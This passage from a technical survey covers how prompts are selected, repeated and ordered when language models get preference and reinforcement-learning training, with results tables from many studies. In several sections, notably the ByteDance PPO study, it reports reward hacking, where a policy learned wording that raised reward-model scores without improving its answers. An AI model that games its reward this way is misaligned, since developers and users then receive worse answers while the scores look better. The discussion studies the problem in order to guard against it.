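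Over several rounds, eva's prompts shifted toward mathematics and coding without anyone directing the change. The policy's answers to such prompts varied widely in reward, so the creator drew them more often and rewrote them, which left more of them to draw from in the next round. Ye and colleagues describe the shift as a useful curriculum, and the policy's MT-Bench ratings for coding, mathematics and reasoning improved. The improvement did not extend to every mathematics test. On GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics, accuracy after DPO fell slightly, from 24.6% to 24.3%.

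For a team that cares about the mix of prompts, this drift is a side effect to control. In the 60,000-prompt pool, 1% of prompts are harmful or look harmful. If eva prepared a round of 20,000, the 4,000 originals would include about 40 of these, while a random draw of 20,000 would include about 200. The rewrites might add more, but only if the policy's responses to such requests differ in reward. If the policy refuses a request six times in nearly the same words, the rewards will barely differ, and the creator is unlikely to pick that request.

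The reward model can also lose accuracy as the prompts change. Ye and colleagues assumed their reward model was always correct, but they acknowledge that eva can generate prompts unlike any in the reward model's training data, and that the reward model would then need further training. A large gap on an unusual prompt may come from a reward-model error, and eva would then generate more prompts like it.

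### When new prompts do not help

New human prompts raised the Arena-Hard win rate in rounds of 10,000 prompts, but the result reversed when Ye and colleagues doubled the size of each round.

| Round | 10,000 new human prompts | 10,000 from eva | 20,000 new human prompts | 20,000 from eva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 51.6% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 59.8% | 60.1% | 47.0% | 59.5% |
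| 3 | 61.2% | 62.0% | 46.8% | 60.0% |
| 4 | not run | 62.2% | not run | 61.4% |

The runs at both round sizes used the same collection of human prompts, so prompt quality is unlikely to explain the fall. Larger rounds mean more updates before the policy writes new responses, but eva improved with equally large rounds, so round size alone can't explain the fall either. Ye and colleagues did not tune the settings extensively, and the settings may have suited one run but not the other. The result does show how fragile a multi-round recipe can be, since a team that had tried only the larger size would have concluded that new human prompts do harm.

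One DPO round on 60,000 human prompts reached 58.9%, while two rounds of 10,000 prompts each reached 59.8% with a third as many prompts in total. As in the earlier comparisons of offline and online training, refreshing the responses helped more than adding data to a round.

The model may also have already trained on prompts that are new to the team. In the pseudo-feedback experiments, training Mathstral-7B on NuminaMath brought no improvement, and the paper's explanation is that Mathstral's developers had already trained it on those problems. In the programming experiments, the last collection added contained only problems solved by programs that read input and print output. Accuracy on APPS rose, but there was no consistent gain on two tests of writing short functions, probably because the added problems were of a different kind.

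Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts in a long PPO run. Its scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then barely improved. More prompts would not have fixed this, because the reward was still increasing. Hou and colleagues think errors in the reward model may be responsible.

They got a very different result when they used extra prompts to train the reward model. Starting with 11,000 mathematics questions, they varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question, which ranged from 5 to 40. They could then compare datasets of equal size, since 11,000 questions with 5 solutions each and 1,375 questions with 40 each both make 55,000 examples. They tested each reward model by having it choose the best of up to 64 answers to new problems. For a given number of examples,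 using more questions always worked better than using more solutions per question, and accuracy rose almost linearly as they added questions. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so results might differ for preferences about tone or safety. More prompts should still help there, because responses to the same prompt have a lot in common and a reward model has to judge prompts it has never seen.

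Hou and colleagues therefore recommend as many varied prompts as possible for the reward model and a moderate number of good ones for the policy. In an online loop where people label the responses, a new prompt can train both models. A team that can collect 20,000 labels would probably do better with one comparison on each of 20,000 prompts than with ten on each of 2,000.

### New responses or old ones

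A team can repeat a prompt by sampling new responses from the current policy and labeling them, or by reusing the stored pair. Stored pairs go out of date as the policy changes.

In multi-round DPO, a stored pair can also have more influence than it should. Many recipes reset the reference model to the latest policy at the start of each round, which returns every pair's margin to zero. The size of a DPO update is proportional to σ(−margin). If earlier training raised a pair's margin to 2, this factor is 0.12 with the old reference model but 0.5 after the reset, so training again pushes the policy strongly toward a preference it has already learned.

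The reason to accept stored responses is that generating new ones is slow. *OPTune* reports that in online DPO, generating responses took 71.8% of the time, training 28.1% and scoring 0.1%. Its method ranks the prompts by the reward of their current responses, samples two new responses for those at the bottom, and keeps the old responses for the rest. All the prompts stay in the training set, so the prompt distribution doesn't change.

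Generation takes 71.8% of a round's original time, so generating fewer responses shortens the round. With new responses for 70% of prompts, a round takes 0.7 × 71.8 + 28.2 = 78.5% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.27. With new responses for half the prompts, the speed-up is 1.56. These two speed-ups are the ends of the range that *OPTune* reports. With no generation at all, the speed-up would be about 3.5. The responses were at most 512 tokens long. With longer responses, generation would take a larger share of the time, and reducing it would save more.

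The case for choosing low-reward prompts is that the half of the prompts with the lowest rewards contributed 68.6% of the total gain between two rounds. But some of this gain would appear even if the policy learned nothing, because a response can score badly through bad luck in sampling, and the next one will then usually score higher. To separate this effect from learning, one would have to sample twice from the same policy and measure how much the bottom half improves.

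Comparing OPTune with a random choice of prompts is a better test, and OPTune's advantage in that comparison is small. The table shows results after three rounds on 48,000 prompts with a version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a large reward gap. The benchmark average covers tests of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Prompts given new responses | AlpacaEval | Benchmark average |
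|---|---|---|
| All | 15.4% | 56.8 |
| 70%, lowest rewards | 16.5% | 57.7 |
| 70%, at random | 15.4% | 57.3 |
| 50%, lowest rewards | 15.6% | 56.9 |
| 50%, at random | 15.3% | 57.3 |

At 50%, random selection had the higher benchmark average. On free-form instructions judged by GPT-4, OPTune was ahead at every ratio. In a small human study, raters preferred OPTune's responses 24% of the time and random selection's 15% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. So choosing by reward probably helps a little. The larger finding is that skipping new responses for 30 to 50% of the prompts in a given round reduces performance very little, however the team chooses those prompts.

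### How many repetitions are too many

The best evidence on repeating prompts comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model generates new responses each time a prompt is repeated. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and varied how often each problem appeared while keeping the total number of prompt uses fixed. With 50,000 total uses, for example, 25 repetitions would mean 2,000 distinct problems and 100 would mean 500. Each smaller set had the same distribution of difficulty as the full one. Accuracy on held-out problems did not fall significantly at up to 25 repetitions, but the models clearly overfitted at 100.

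*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) reports a less favorable result with fewer repetitions. The method stores problems that the policy solves between 25% and 75% of the time and brings them back later with new responses. A problem must wait ten steps before it returns and can return up to 15 times. Stored problems can fill up to three-quarters of a batch of 32, leaving eight places for prompts from the full dataset. At that rate, one pass through 13,000 problems would take about 1,600 steps, compared with about 400 without replay.

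In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy rose faster at first than with ordinary training, but it levelled off early and ordinary training caught up. In two of the three comparisons, Baroian and Berger ran ordinary training for longer, and it levelled off about two points higher. They suspect that they repeated a small group of problems too often.

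Repeating problems 15 times caused trouble in Prompt Replay, while 25 repetitions were harmless in Tan and colleagues' study. Tan and colleagues repeated every problem in their set equally often, so the proportions of easy and hard problems stayed the same. Prompt Replay repeats only problems of medium difficulty, which changes the mix as well as the number of repetitions. Many passes through a small but representative set may do less harm than fewer passes through a narrow one. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, and Baroian and Berger ran each setting only once.

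The choice of model also matters. When Baroian and Berger trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same 32 problems at every step, it did at least as well as it did with all 13,000. They discarded their tests on that model because earlier research had found that Qwen2.5 models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, so their scores can rise without the policy learning anything from the problems. The limit of 25 repetitions also comes from the Qwen2.5 family, and it would be more convincing if someone reproduced it on another family.

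The number of passes can also distort a comparison between prompt sets. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which compares verifiable rewards with reward-model scores, accuracy on the HumanEval programming test after one pass ranged from 7.3% to 73.2% depending on the training set, mostly because some models learned the expected answer format faster than others. From the fifth pass to the fifteenth, the runs had similar coding and mathematics scores.

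None of these limits should carry over directly to preference training. A mathematics checker gives the right label however often a problem is repeated, but a reward model makes errors, and each repetition gives the policy another chance to find a response that exploits them. The risk is greater with stored responses, because the policy sees the same labels each time, including the wrong ones. In the long PPO run, reward kept rising but test scores did not, which suggests that the useful number of repetitions may be much lower than 25.

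### Forgetting and replay

When a round leaves out a kind of prompt, updates on other prompts can make the policy worse at it, and nothing in that round's objective corrects the decline. Researchers call a severe decline of this kind catastrophic forgetting. The KL penalty gives some protection, but if a recipe resets the reference model each round, the penalty only limits how far the policy moves within that round. After five rounds, the policy may be far from the original model.

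Few studies directly measure forgetting between preference rounds, and the related evidence is mixed. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Tan and colleagues found small gains in coding and science, but the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, PPO reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.4% to 69.4% in the worst case and left it nearly unchanged in others. One round of eva, which favors mathematics and coding, changed scores on six other benchmarks by at most about 0.6 points. These tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which the model acquired in pretraining. Habits from an earlier preference round, such as refusing requests politely, are more recent and may be easier to lose, but these tests would not detect the loss.

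A drop in one evaluation can be temporary. In *Where and What to Reward?*, a run that combined verifiable rewards with a reward model got worse at mathematics, coding and chat by the fifth pass but later recovered.

Replay puts the missing prompts back. Baroian and Berger describe the arrangement as a mixture

$$Q(x)=\varepsilon\,S(x)+(1-\varepsilon)\,D(x)$$

where S is the distribution of the prompts that the team currently favors, D is the distribution of the full pool, and ε is the share of the round that goes to the favored prompts. As long as ε is below 1, every prompt in the pool has some chance of appearing, so the policy pays a price for getting worse at any of them. Prompts that are still too hard also get another chance once the policy has improved. This argument is theoretical, and their experiments did not measure forgetting.

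The terminology is slightly confusing, because Prompt Replay repeats useful recent problems to speed up learning, while drawing from the full pool protects against forgetting. Replay meant to prevent forgetting has to include prompts that the policy already handles well. In the 60,000-prompt case, a team that has split its pool into three could fill 4,000 of the 20,000 places in the second round with prompts from the first, chosen to cover every kind of request.

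With verifiable rewards and new responses, prompts that the policy still always answers correctly produce no preference pairs and don't affect training. If the policy starts to make mistakes on them, pairs appear and training corrects the mistakes. A reward model, however, gives slightly different scores to almost any two responses, so a recipe that always pairs the best with the worst will keep training on differences that don't matter. Requiring a minimum gap between the two scores solves this. Some of the programming runs in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* required the preferred program to pass at least 40 to 60 percentage points more of the tests than the rejected one, though the purpose was to guard against faulty test cases.

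There is little evidence about how much replay is enough. Ye and colleagues varied the share of rewrites in each batch of online eva, drawing the remaining prompts from the original set. The final Arena-Hard win rate was 61.3% with 25% rewrites, 62.4% with 50% and 62.0% with 75%, so the policy did about equally well whether original prompts made up a quarter, half or three-quarters of the batch. Arena-Hard can't show how the mix affected performance on rare kinds of request.

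A more drastic remedy is to restart from the initial model. *CoScale-RL* (2026) trains over several rounds, collecting more solutions to problems the model can't yet solve and moving problems into reinforcement learning once it can. In the last round, it retrains the initial model to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Ye and colleagues tried something similar for a different reason, training the original Gemma model on the original and generated prompts together. It reached 59.8% on Arena-Hard, against 60.1% for the policy trained in successive rounds. Restarting therefore barely reduced quality, but it took more data in the final run, and a team can only do it if it has kept the prompts from every earlier round.

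## Choosing prompts by difficulty

A policy can learn little from prompts that are far too easy or far too hard. When a checker marks each answer right or wrong, the useful prompts are those the policy solves some of the time. There is no such simple rule when a reward model scores the answers, and the published advice conflicts. A study of DPO recommends the prompts with the highest average scores, while a study of PPO recommends those with the lowest.

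### When every response gets the same score

Suppose a policy solves a problem with probability p, its pass rate, and the team samples k responses. They are all correct with probability pᵏ and all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

| Pass rate | 5 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
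| 5% or 95% | 23% | 34% | 56% |
| 10% or 90% | 41% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% or 75% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

DPO can form a pair only when the responses sampled for a problem include both a correct and an incorrect one. With five samples per prompt, a problem with a 50% pass rate requires about 5 responses per usable pair, while one with a 1% pass rate requires about 100.

The same condition applies to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for checkable problems. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

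Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) prove in *ThinkPrior* that the squared advantages have the same sum in every group that contains both successes and failures. In a group of eight with one success, the success has an advantage of 2.47 and each failure has −0.35. In a group of eight split evenly, the advantages are 0.94 and −0.94. The squares sum to 7 in both cases. Under GRPO, difficulty therefore mainly affects how often a prompt produces a training signal and has little effect on the size of that signal.

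### Small reward spread and vanishing gradients

A reward model gives graded scores, so the relevant quantity is the reward spread. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for any bounded reward,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,\mathrm{SD}(x)^{2/3}$$

The bound limits the size of the gradient of V(x), the policy's expected reward on prompt x. SD(x) is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses, L is the maximum response length, and γ(x) measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. If the standard deviation falls to an eighth, the bound falls to a quarter.

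The gradient is an average over responses, each weighted by its reward minus the expected reward. If the likely responses all get about the same reward, these weights are close to zero and so is the gradient, whether the responses are all good or all bad. For example, if a policy answers a dangerous question in the same harmful way 999 times out of 1,000, its gradient on that question is tiny, even though the policy has a lot to learn.

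Razin, Zhou and colleagues show that PPO has the same problem. In three of the seven datasets they examined, many prompts had almost no reward spread even though the average reward was low, and reinforcement learning barely improved the responses to those prompts. Raising the learning rate or sampling more randomly did not adequately fix the problem, but training the model on example answers first did help. For some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

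Reward spread depends on the policy and the reward model as well as the prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low average spread sets a minimum training time, however accurate the reward model is. A reward model can rank every response correctly but give them all nearly the same score. Its scores can also vary widely across one policy's responses and barely across another's, so a prompt labeled useful for one model may not be useful for another.

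Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, derive a similar bound for DPO. They convert the score gap between each pair of responses into a preference probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, then take the variance of those probabilities. The bound is of little use at the start of training, when the policy's implicit reward is zero for every response, so the version for an external reward model needs an extra term for the disagreement between the two rewards. In their experiments, they trained two models on two prompt collections, using only half the prompts each time. The half with the highest preference variance gave length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates 0.2 to 3.4 points above those from a random half, while the low-variance half was only 0.1 to 0.9 points below random. Preference variance is evidently useful for choosing prompts,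 but low-variance prompts are still useful for training.

Choosing prompts by preference variance also gave an unadjusted win rate 1 to 2 points higher than choosing them by the gap between the best and worst scores. In eva's comparison of scores, however, the gap did well and the variance of raw rewards did badly. One likely reason is that a preference probability can't go above 1, which limits the influence of a single extreme score.

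### The case for easy prompts

Spread is separate from difficulty in the everyday sense. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by mean reward. They sampled ten responses to each of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model, and treated a low average as a sign that the prompt was hard. They then used DPO to train some policies on the hardest quarter of the prompts and others on an equal number drawn from the rest, pairing the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval.

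| Policy | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Same number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts still improved every policy, but they improved the first two less than easier prompts did. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap almost disappeared. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity. But the Tulu and Llama policies have the same base model and number of parameters, so the relevant difference must lie in their later training. The Tulu policy had only learned to imitate example answers.

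Keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts worked better than using all of them.

| Policy | Prompts | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | All | 34.4% | 38.8% |
| Tulu | Random 30% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Tulu | Easiest 30% | 38.9% | 40.1% |
| Mistral | All | 29.2% | 21.2% |
| Mistral | Random 30% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
| Mistral | Easiest 30% | 31.4% | 23.1% |

The AlpacaEval gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Xiao and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare different cutoffs, and 30% did best. On Arena-Hard, the gains over the full set are 1.3 and 1.9 points, within the benchmark's sampling error. The advantage over a random 30% is larger and appears on both benchmarks. With two other reward models, the easiest 30% again beat the full set on AlpacaEval, by 2.5 and 3.1 points.

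In practice, a prompt's mean reward carries information about its difficulty, even though nothing in reward model training makes these averages comparable across prompts. Only score gaps between responses to the same prompt matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model could add 5 to its score for every response to one prompt without changing its training loss. Still, when GPT-4o rated the difficulty of a sample of prompts, its ratings fell in the same quarter as the mean reward more than 85% of the time. Rankings from two reward models had a correlation of 0.72, and rankings from two policies had a correlation of 0.68.

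Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion about hard preference pairs. They trained models on half of a dataset, measured the DPO loss on each pair in the other half, and called pairs with a high loss difficult. Leaving out the most difficult pairs raised AlpacaEval win rates by 9 to 16% over ordinary DPO. To test whether wrong labels made these pairs harmful, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and performance still fell when training reached those pairs. It is therefore unlikely that most of the labels were backwards, but they could still have been close to random, since reversing a random label leaves it random.

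A pair can be hard to rank even when its prompt is easy, for example when the two answers are nearly identical. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore treats prompt difficulty and pair difficulty as separate sources of noise in DPO's gradient.

### The case for low-scoring prompts

In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters with PPO. They added five million prompts to their original million, but training on all six million brought no improvement. Performance peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined.

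For many tasks, their reward came from a language model that compared the policy's response with a reference answer. The score ran from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. For reasoning problems, the reference was a known correct answer. For other tasks, another reward model chose the best of several responses from the model before reinforcement learning, and that response became the reference.

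About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, so the policy appeared to be outperforming reference answers that were supposed to be hard to beat. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of wording that raised the score without improving the answer, which is a form of reward hacking. The hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

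They therefore adopted a selection method called Pre-PPO, which normalizes scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing, and keeps the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts. They used the 25-billion-parameter model to rank prompts for both model sizes. They added the selected prompts to the original million and changed the training order, starting with coding problems, then adding mathematics, and finally everything else. The table compares this combined method with PPO on the original million prompts.

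| Model | Test set | Original prompts | Pre-PPO, code and mathematics first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | Standard | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| 25 billion | Harder | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| 150 billion | Standard | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| 150 billion | Harder | 34.0 | 35.4 |

Human ratings of the larger model also rose, from 64.4 to 67.6. On the harder test set, Pre-PPO alone raised the larger model's score from 34.0 to 35.1, which was most of the total gain. Starting training with code and mathematics added another 0.3 points overall, and about a point each in coding and in science and mathematics. The smaller model's coding performance passed the baseline's plateau within 1,000 steps.

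Performance got worse when the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, which supports the claim that the higher-scoring prompts did harm. The experiment lacks a control that keeps a random 10% of the new prompts, which would show how much of the gain came from choosing low scores and how much from adding fewer prompts.

Training started with code because its rewards were reliable. When a program checked the answers, test scores kept improving throughout training. When a model compared responses with correct answers, scores improved until about step 2,800, and when a reward model chose the references, they improved until about step 2,100. Using the reliable rewards first lets the policy learn from them before it starts hacking the others.

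### Why the advice conflicts

Xiao and colleagues removed hard prompts from a set, while Shen and colleagues added low-scoring prompts to a large set that they left intact. If the added prompts were 10% of five million, they made up only a third of the final mixture. Both results could therefore be right, even for the same model.

A low score also meant different things in the two studies. For Xiao and colleagues, a reward model had rated the policy's responses poorly compared with responses to other prompts, while for Shen and colleagues, the policy had done poorly compared with a reference answer to the same prompt. This difference could explain much of the conflict, but neither study tested this by ranking its prompts both ways.

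The ByteDance team has direct evidence of reward hacking from reading responses and from the decline during long training runs. DPO on fixed pairs gives the policy fewer chances to find and exploit errors in the reward model. Easy prompts may therefore be safe for a short DPO run and harmful in a long PPO run. This is plausible, but testing it would require running both algorithms on the same prompts.

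The rule for building pairs is another possible explanation. On a hard prompt, even the best of five responses may be poor, and DPO will still train the policy toward it. PPO has no fixed pairs and can sample again once the policy has improved. Xiao and colleagues tested part of this explanation by choosing the preferred response to hard prompts from 20 samples, or taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model. Neither change meaningfully improved the length-adjusted win rate, and one run with the larger model's responses scored 26.1%, compared with 34.4% for ordinary training. Poor preferred responses are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although the larger model's responses were off-policy, which may have caused other problems.

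The strength of the policy is the explanation with the best experimental support. Besides the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and estimated how much of a dataset, sorted from easy to hard, each could use before performance fell. The best share rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. ByteDance's models were larger still. A stronger policy explains why hard prompts stop hurting performance, but not why high-scoring prompts would start hurting it. The reward hacking seems necessary to explain that.

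Reward spread alone doesn't determine which prompts are best to train on either. In creative writing and role-play, Shen and colleagues found that the prompts whose responses differed most in wording had the highest scores and the largest score differences, and that Pre-PPO mostly left them out. According to the gradient bounds, these prompts should have allowed the fastest learning. Shen and colleagues suspect that learning such coarse differences early makes it harder to learn fine ones later. It is also possible that the policy quickly learned to exploit the reward model on these prompts.

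### Difficulty filters with verifiable rewards

With a reliable checker, hacking is much less of a concern and the evidence is more consistent. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (*Hard Examples Are All You Need*, 2025) sampled several answers to each training problem to estimate its difficulty, then trained models with GRPO on the hardest, middle, easiest or a random 10% of problems. The table gives the gains in GSM8K accuracy in percentage points.

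| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

Training on the hardest problems worked far better than training on the easiest, but only 1 to 5 points better than training on a random selection. On a small task about tracking shuffled objects, the gain over random selection was 4 to 15 points. Pikus and colleagues also report a score of 40.0% on a difficult mathematics competition, against 33.3% for the untrained model, but the competition has 15 questions, so the difference is one problem.

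These results fit the pass-rate formula because "hardest" is relative to the pool. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and even the hardest tenth produced mixed results for Qwen3-4B in 34% of training steps, compared with 4% for the easiest tenth. If the pool had contained research problems, the hardest tenth might have produced no successes. A team therefore needs to check pass rates as well as the ranking.

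Filters can also work during training. DAPO, a widely used method, samples extra prompts, discards those whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps useless groups out of training but still uses compute to generate them. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reduces this compute by sampling only four to eight responses per prompt at first. It generates the rest, typically up to a total of 16 to 64, only for prompts that look useful.

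### Predicting difficulty without sampling

Several methods try to avoid the computation needed for screening by predicting pass rates. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) introduces MoPPS, which keeps a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate based on the policy's earlier successes and failures. GRESO uses past rewards to skip prompts that are likely to be uninformative.

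Such estimates depend on the prompt's history, which is missing if the policy has never tried the prompt and out of date if it last tried it 500 steps ago. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, address both problems by training a small model on the results for all prompts. If the policy has recently improved at one kind of geometry problem, the small model can raise its predicted pass rates for similar problems. They report training up to twice as fast as with uniform sampling. Their method also matched or beat methods that screen prompts by sampling responses, with up to 69% less generation. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) instead treats each pass rate as a quantity that drifts during training. Its predictions were consistently more accurate than those of MoPPS, and its method naturally returns to prompts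 that haven't been used for a long time.

Sha and colleagues' method, ThinkPrior, works from the first step, before the policy has any history. A smaller model answers every prompt 16 times, and ThinkPrior uses its success rates as initial estimates, then updates them with the policy's own results. The method also accounts for how certain each estimate is. With eight samples, a prompt whose pass rate is known to be 50% has a 99% chance of mixed results. If the pass rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the average is still 50%, but the chance of mixed results is only 78%.

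They tested the method by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 mathematics problems.

| Method | Responses generated per step | Groups with uniform results, first ten steps | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64 | 37.9% | 54.5% |
| MoPPS | 64 | 42.5% | 56.1% |
| GRESO | 64 | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| ThinkPrior | 64 | 13.8% | 56.1% |
| DAPO | about 138 | 36.2% | 60.5% |
| ThinkPrior with DAPO | about 123 | 15.8% | 60.5% |

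ThinkPrior clearly reduced wasted groups but did little for accuracy. In a larger comparison, with 16 runs per method, it had 55% fewer uniform groups at the start than the same method without the smaller model's estimates, but it was not significantly more accurate. Combined with DAPO, it saved about 875 responses per run. The smaller model had to generate 4,000 responses first, so the net savings depend on how much less compute that model needs and how many training runs reuse its estimates.

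Predicted pass rates can also guide how many responses to sample for each prompt. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep the batch of prompts unchanged and use these predictions to divide the sampling budget among them. A model's uncertainty about its own answers seems to be a poor substitute for a pass rate. In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that selecting mathematics problems by standard uncertainty scores worked no better than selecting them at random.

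### Easy-to-hard ordering

A curriculum orders the prompts, usually from easy to hard, and may leave the set unchanged. The evidence that this helps is weak. In Xiao and colleagues' DPO experiments, going from easy to hard gave a win rate of 33.8%, against 34.4% in random order. Gao and colleagues found that nearly all of their gain came from leaving out difficult pairs, and that sorting the remaining pairs made little difference.

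Results with verifiable rewards are similar. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared several curricula with uniform sampling on deductive reasoning and found no consistent benefit across models, datasets and training methods. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) found that the best order depends on the task. Going from easy to hard beat random order on Sudoku (20.5% against 16.4%), made almost no difference on synthetic mathematics problems (35.0% against 35.3%) and did worse on programming (58.0% against 60.7%).

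A fixed curriculum doesn't account for changes in difficulty as the policy learns. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) finds that a ranking made with the initial model becomes less accurate as training goes on, and proposes re-ranking each batch just before using it. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rate each problem's difficulty, then adjusts the target difficulty based on the policy's recent rewards. These adaptive methods are closer to filters than to traditional curricula because they keep targeting problems the policy solves some of the time.

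ByteDance's schedule of code first and mathematics second orders prompts by how trustworthy their rewards are. It is also not a difficulty curriculum, so its modest success is not evidence for training on easy prompts before hard ones.

### Difficulty when a preference model gives the rewards

Prompts need reward spread whether the rewards come from a checker or a reward model, because the gradient bound holds for both. But the advice to choose prompts of medium difficulty applies less directly to reward models. When rewards are 0 or 1, the pass rate p determines both the mean, p, and the variance, p(1 − p), so a prompt with a medium mean always has a large spread. With a reward model, the mean and variance can vary independently. Responses with a medium average score may all be similarly mediocre, and a prompt with a high average may still have one terrible response among ten. A team that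 wants the equivalent of a pass-rate filter should measure spread directly and treat mean reward as separate information.

Spread is also less reliable when it comes from a reward model, since two scores can differ because of length, style or scoring errors. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, so a group whose scores differ by a hundredth gets advantages as large as one whose scores differ by several points. A minimum score gap, like the one for replayed prompts, would remove groups with such small differences, though the right threshold depends on the reward model's scale. For large spreads, the remedy is to read a sample of the high-scoring responses and check that they are really better, as ByteDance did.

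Measuring difficulty can require more responses than a round of training. Sampling ten responses to each of the 60,000 prompts in the pool would produce 600,000 responses, nearly twice the 320,000 in one of the team's rounds. But the team already has scores for every prompt it used in the previous round, so it can calculate each prompt's mean and spread without generating more responses. For prompts it hasn't used, it could sample fewer responses or use another model's difficulty ranking. The correlation of 0.68 between policies suggests that such a ranking would be a rough guide.

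Any such filter also changes the mix of prompts. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a paper on adaptive curricula, points out that the prompts a policy learns most from may not resemble the ones its developers want it to handle. If creative writing gets higher scores than medical questions, keeping the easiest 30% of the whole pool will fill the round with creative writing. Ranking prompts within each kind, as Shen and colleagues did, lets the team control the proportions. It won't help with a harmful request that the policy answers badly every time, because the spread of scores for those answers is close to zero. The policy needs example answers to such a request, or a better response from another source, before it can learn from comparisons.

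## Choosing prompts where the model is uncertain

A difficulty filter favors prompts the policy can learn from, regardless of labeling cost. When people provide the labels, a team also has to decide which comparisons are worth paying for. Active learning makes this choice with an acquisition function, a formula that scores how useful it would be to label a candidate prompt or pair. Most of these formulas are based on uncertainty, but researchers use "uncertainty" to mean at least three different quantities that often rank prompts differently.

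### Three kinds of uncertainty

**Entropy of the policy's responses.** This measures how varied the policy's answers to a prompt are:

$$H(x)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

To estimate the policy's entropy on a prompt, a team samples several responses and averages their negative log-probabilities. The entropy is zero if the policy always gives the same answer, and about 6.2 if it chooses evenly among 500 answers. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so prompts that invite long answers tend to have high entropy. The formula doesn't include the reward, so entropy doesn't indicate which answers are better.

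**Epistemic uncertainty of the reward model.** This is the part of the uncertainty that more labels would remove. The usual way to estimate it is to train an ensemble of K reward models and measure how much they disagree. If model k gives probability p_k that the first response beats the second, and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, the disagreement is

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)=h\!\left(\frac1K\sum_k p_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_k h(p_k)$$

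The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions. If all the models give the same probability, U is zero, even when that probability is 50%.

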